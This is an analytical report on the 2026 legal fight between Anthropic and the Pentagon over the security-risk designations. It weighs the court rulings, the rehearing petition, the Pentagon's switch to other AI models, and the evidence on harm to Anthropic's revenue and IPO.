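- The Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards.
- The two sides had recently disagreed about Claude's use in military operations.
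- Relations were so bad that Amodei had called some of the Pentagon's statements lies.

Against all this, the panel considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained."

The judges may have overstated what a stay would have required. They wrote that it would force the military "to prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor," but Lin's injunction had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a stay could have done the same. Hegseth himself had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The judges' concern makes more sense for subcontracts, which the Pentagon could not have ended as easily.

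The panel sped up the case partly because Anthropic would probably suffer harm while it waited. It called the questions Anthropic raised "novel and difficult" and did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

Lin used much stronger language than the panel, writing in a heading that the government's measures "threaten to cripple Anthropic." The revenue forecasts alone do not quite support this, since even a loss of several billion dollars would have left most of the business intact. The danger was greater if investors also lost confidence, because Anthropic needed their continued support. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company was losing a great deal of money and had committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

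### Anthropic's business since March

Investors kept backing Anthropic. Particle News reports that the company raised $65 billion in a funding round shortly before it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, when its annualised revenue was $47 billion. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts a $2 trillion valuation at roughly 31 times July's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of about $65 billion a year.

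| Time in 2026 | Government measures in force | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the two posts | None | About $14 billion | About $380 billion |
| Early March | Both posts and both designations | Nearly $20 billion | No new figure |
| Around the end of May | The Section 4713 designation | $47 billion | About $965 billion |
| July | The Section 4713 designation | About $65 billion | No new figure |
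| November, at the stock market listing | The Section 4713 designation, upheld in September | No new figure | About $1.5 trillion |

The early March figure is weak evidence about the harm, because businesses often take months to change suppliers and much of the revenue came from sales made before the posts. The later figures are better evidence and make it very unlikely that the Section 4713 designation crippled the company. They also suggest that the Washington panel was right to call that risk contained.

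Anthropic lost work at the Pentagon. In June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune. Hegseth boasted that the department had kicked Anthropic out of the building "forever." The two-thirds figure reflects the Pentagon's use of Claude, not Anthropic's revenue, and the Pentagon could have made the same change without calling the company a security risk.

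Most private-sector customers seem to have stayed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Claude despite complaints about its cost and restrictions. But Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted by GDN Online, expected any broader damage to last until the dispute ended.

In the prospectus for its initial public offering, published in October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the President's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.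 Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide.

These are warnings of possible harm. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. But a company that knew it had already suffered a material loss could mislead investors by describing it only as a possibility. The word "may" is therefore slight evidence that Anthropic had not identified a material loss by October.

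The September ruling did not deter investors either. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its proposed range, and raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the sum a record. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, although American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

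The designation could still have harmed Anthropic. If annualised revenue would otherwise have reached $50 billion by the end of May instead of $47 billion, the company lost billions in potential sales even though its revenue had more than tripled since February. But demand was straining its supply of computing power, so it could probably have sold other customers some of the capacity that a departing contractor gave up. The share price is even less informative about the harm, since investors were mostly betting on the future of AI.

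Other events also make the effect hard to isolate. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers until the government lifted the restrictions. A business that hesitated to buy Claude that summer may have been worried about another shutdown rather than the designation. Comparing sales before and after the September ruling would be a poor way to measure the effect, because the designation it upheld had been in force since March.

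Reports on the prospectus give no measured loss from the designation. A useful estimate would compare Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after March. Anthropic has the records to do this, but the figures it gave in court were forecasts made in March, and it has had little reason to publish a measured figure that might be small.

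## What the two judgments leave in force, and the request for rehearing

The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its purchases, but the other agencies that lost in California cannot drop Claude just because the President told them to. Military contractors are affected by both rulings. Neither court has ordered anyone to use Claude, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put it back on a military network.

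### What each order does

Lin's March injunction suspended both posts and the Section 3252 designation while she decided the case. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic and hire a competitor, as long as it did not rely on the measures she had blocked. The injunction mattered most to civilian agencies and to contractors' private business, because the Section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon purchases.

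Her August judgment made this protection permanent. She set out the exact terms in a separate order. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), that order preserves the military's right to stop using Claude and choose another provider.

In its judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained why Anthropic needed two remedies. One was vacatur, which cancels an agency's decision. The government had asked Judge Lin to send the designation and the Hegseth post back to the Pentagon for correction and leave them in force in the meantime. Ninth Circuit judges decide such requests by weighing the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption cancelling the decision would cause. They once left a faulty decision in place because cancelling it could have led to regional blackouts. Lin found serious errors and no evidence of disruption.

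Vacatur would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the President's order again, so Lin added a permanent injunction. She made one exception, for the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a role in which it controls the two mortgage companies. The government had argued that courts cannot interfere with that role, and Anthropic never responded.

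An injunction normally binds only the parties to a case and people acting with them. So an agency that Anthropic did not sue could in theory still follow the President's order, though its lawyers would know that a federal judge had found the order unconstitutional.

The September judgment had little immediate effect because the Section 4713 designation had been in force since March. Katsas and Rao denied both of Anthropic's petitions. The second petition challenged the Pentagon's 3 June decision to reaffirm the designation (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Anthropic filed it as a precaution, in case a court held that the first petition did not cover the later decision.

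The Washington judges did not review the President's order, and their decision did not affect Lin's judgment against the agencies that followed that order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) nonetheless describes the decision as a victory for Trump as well as the Pentagon.

### Who may use Claude now

| User | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon office | Buy a competitor's model | Buy Claude, directly or through a contractor, in any purchase the designation covers |
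| A civilian agency that lost in California | Buy Claude, or drop it for ordinary reasons such as cost | Drop Claude because of the President's order |
| A contractor, in its work for the Pentagon | Use another company's model | Bring in Anthropic as a subcontractor |
| The same contractor, in its other business | Use Claude, and buy from or sell to Anthropic | Neither designation sets a limit here |

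The third row is the hardest to apply. In its April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor "on work performed for the Department." The September majority, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, instead described the danger as "the continued integration of Claude into the Department's information systems."

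A contractor might buy an ordinary Claude licence, use the model to help write a program, and deliver the program to the Army without Claude in it. Anthropic would not be a subcontractor in the usual sense. The government told Lin that it would allow this kind of use under Section 3252, but that assurance concerned a designation she has since cancelled. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer also told Pentagon components to write restrictions into their contracts, so a contractor has to read each contract to see whether it forbids more than the designation does.

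*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises companies to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation does not require this, but it may be cheaper for a firm that does most of its business with the military and would otherwise have to prove that its Pentagon work is free of Claude. A company with one small Army contract would probably do better to keep Claude and separate its Army work from the rest.

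CCIA, the trade association, says the ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors. If enough of them respond by giving up Claude altogether, Hegseth will get part of what he wanted from the contractor ban, even though Lin struck it down.

Civilian agencies have more freedom, but it is hard to tell how much they use it. The General Services Administration put Anthropic back in its catalogue in April, which lets agencies buy Claude but does not show that they did. An agency that let its trial of Claude lapse in August would not have breached the injunction unless it was acting on the President's order, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that it was. NASA, at least, had begun to deploy Mythos.

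Neither judgment concerned Trump's June memorandum against suppliers' usage limits, so an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could still cite the memorandum as a reason to drop Claude, without mentioning the February order.

### The Pentagon's move to other models

The Chief Information Officer's 180-day period ended at the start of September, before the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's models. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work in Maven, a Palantir system, had moved "months ago."

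The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report from 5 October carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The military had used Claude in Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to the same article. A week later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no effect on operations, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The National Security Agency may be an exception. It was reportedly using Mythos in April, but it is unclear whether it still does.

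Michael and Sankar both had reasons to say the change went well, since Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Palantir sells Maven. Michael said that troops liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he gave no measurements. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government computers. This is not a fair comparison of the models, because the official also complained that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

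Michael also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He is right, and the Pentagon could have corrected the mistake without accusing anyone of endangering national security.

The Pentagon no longer depends on Anthropic, which weakens one argument for keeping the designation. In April the Washington judges worried that suspending it would force the military to keep relying on an unwanted supplier during a war. Lifting it now would disrupt very little. It would still matter to Anthropic, which cannot bid on the purchases the designation covers or act as a contractor's supplier for them.

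### What Anthropic asks the full court to decide

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision or, failing that, for all the active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the filing's main argument about the statute, that the ruling gives "virtually unchecked power" over contractors to "the Secretary (and others)," even if nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. The "others" are the heads of other agencies, to whom the 2018 Act gives the same power. On the majority's reading, the Energy Secretary could use it against a software company whose product refuses certain requests.

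"Virtually unchecked" is a slight exaggeration, because a Secretary must still follow the statute's steps and may have to defend the decision in court. But those checks protect a supplier much less under the majority's broad definition.

Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. This may be its best argument for rehearing, because the same court had ruled in August that the Pentagon should have warned the Chinese company Hesai before listing it. One purpose of a full-court hearing is to keep the court's decisions consistent. The government can reply that Anthropic got its chance to respond afterwards.

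The speech claim is a less promising reason for rehearing. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic can argue that he misread the evidence about Hegseth's motive, but full courts usually rehear cases to settle a rule of law, and seldom to reconsider one official's reasons.

Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. Under the federal rules for appeals, a court may rehear a case if the panel's decision conflicts with a ruling of the Supreme Court, the same court or another appeals court. Lin sits on a district court, so a conflict with her ruling does not meet this test, and her ruling also concerned a different statute.

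The rules also allow a rehearing on a question "of exceptional importance," and the conflict helps Anthropic more on that ground. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to these designations, so no other appeals court can read Section 4713 differently. If the majority made a mistake, only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress can correct it.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation. Court rules bar the Pentagon from answering the rehearing petition unless the judges ask it to, so its silence in court would mean little. Judges ordinarily ask for an answer before granting a petition, so a request for one would be the first sign of their interest. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, and there was no reported order by early December.

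### How likely is a rehearing?

A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing, and the D.C. Circuit grants only a handful even in a busy year. Morse nevertheless thinks the court will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule a panel that sided with a president, but a forecast also requires knowing how often it declines to. Three reversals would be a strong pattern if there had been four requests, but not if there had been forty.

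The membership of the court is better evidence. The order in the D.C. Circuit's *Harris v. Bessent* (2025) lists eleven active judges, including seven appointed by Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Fox News reported that the full court voted 7–4 in that case to reinstate two federal labour board members whom Trump had fired, reversing a panel that had sided with him. Henderson, Katsas, Rao and Justin Walker dissented.

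If the same eleven judges are still active, Anthropic needs six votes. It could get them from the seven judges who voted to restore the board members. Those seven include Michelle Childs, Florence Pan and Bradley Garcia, who wrote the Hesai opinion. Henderson has already agreed with Anthropic about the statute, though judges who dissent from a panel's decision do not always vote to rehear it. The Volokh Conspiracy reasoned similarly in December 2025, when it called a different ruling for the President "a good candidate for rehearing (and reversal) en banc" because of the court's composition, though it then qualified that prediction.

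But the seven do not always step in. In May 2025 Katsas and Rao, over a dissent, suspended much of an order protecting the government broadcaster Voice of America. The full court later restored funding for related broadcasters but let the staffing part of the panel's ruling stand, as Lawfare recounts. The administration meanwhile dismissed 600 Voice of America contractors.

The judges may also worry that the Supreme Court would reverse them. Six weeks after the full court restored the two board members, the justices allowed Trump to remove them again while their cases continued. A judge who doubts the September ruling might therefore prefer not to take up a dispute about military technology.

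Anthropic's chances of a rehearing are therefore much better than an ordinary petitioner's, but this record doesn't show that the court is likely to grant one. Even if the court does, contractors are unlikely to get immediate relief. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's designation would stay in force until the judges suspended it or set it aside.

### The California appeal and the Supreme Court

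The government's appeal of the March injunction is No. 26-2011 in the Ninth Circuit. Lin's final judgment has made that appeal largely moot, because an appeals court usually has no reason to review temporary protection once permanent protection has replaced it. The government had 60 days to appeal the final judgment.

In any such appeal, the government would find it hard to revive the Section 3252 designation. Lin set it aside on several separate statutory and constitutional grounds, and the government would have to defeat nearly all of them. It would gain little by reviving the designation, because Section 4713 already lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from a wider range of systems.

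The government has more at stake in the rest of the judgment. A future administration would not want Lin's ruling against the President's order to stand as an example for other companies. The contractor ban is a poor subject for an appeal after what the government's lawyers conceded.

Either side could eventually ask the Supreme Court to take its case, and Anthropic could do so within 90 days of a refusal to rehear the Washington case. The justices choose most of their cases, often to resolve disagreements between appeals courts, but no other appeals court can disagree about Section 4713. They could still decide that the power is important enough to review, especially if other agencies start using it. A Ninth Circuit decision upholding Lin on retaliation would give them another reason, although the government could answer that the two courts had reviewed different measures and evidence.

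### Ways to end the dispute without a court

By its own terms, the Section 4713 designation lasts only until Hegseth changes or withdraws it, which he could do with a letter. The 2018 Act also requires agency heads to review these determinations every year, so the first review is due by March 2027. By then the Pentagon will have been working without Claude for months and will find it harder to argue that only a designation can keep the model out.

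In the simplest settlement, Hegseth would lift the designation and buy nothing from Anthropic, which would leave the company roughly where an ordinary cancellation would have left it. A settlement that brought Claude back would be much harder to reach, because the June memorandum rules out contracts that preserve the two usage limits, and Anthropic has already given up a great deal of business to keep those limits.

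*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on 3 September that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But the Pentagon official responded by reaffirming the ban. After winning in September, the Pentagon has even less reason to compromise before the court rules on the petition.

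A settlement of the Washington case would also do little for other companies, because the majority's reading of Section 4713 would normally still bind later panels of the D.C. Circuit. Congress could change that by amending the definition to require malice or to exclude restrictions that a supplier discloses in its contract. Either amendment would protect a company that openly limits its product and would still let the Pentagon buy from someone else. Congress could also resolve the original argument by deciding when the military may use AI to select targets or to analyse purchased data about Americans.
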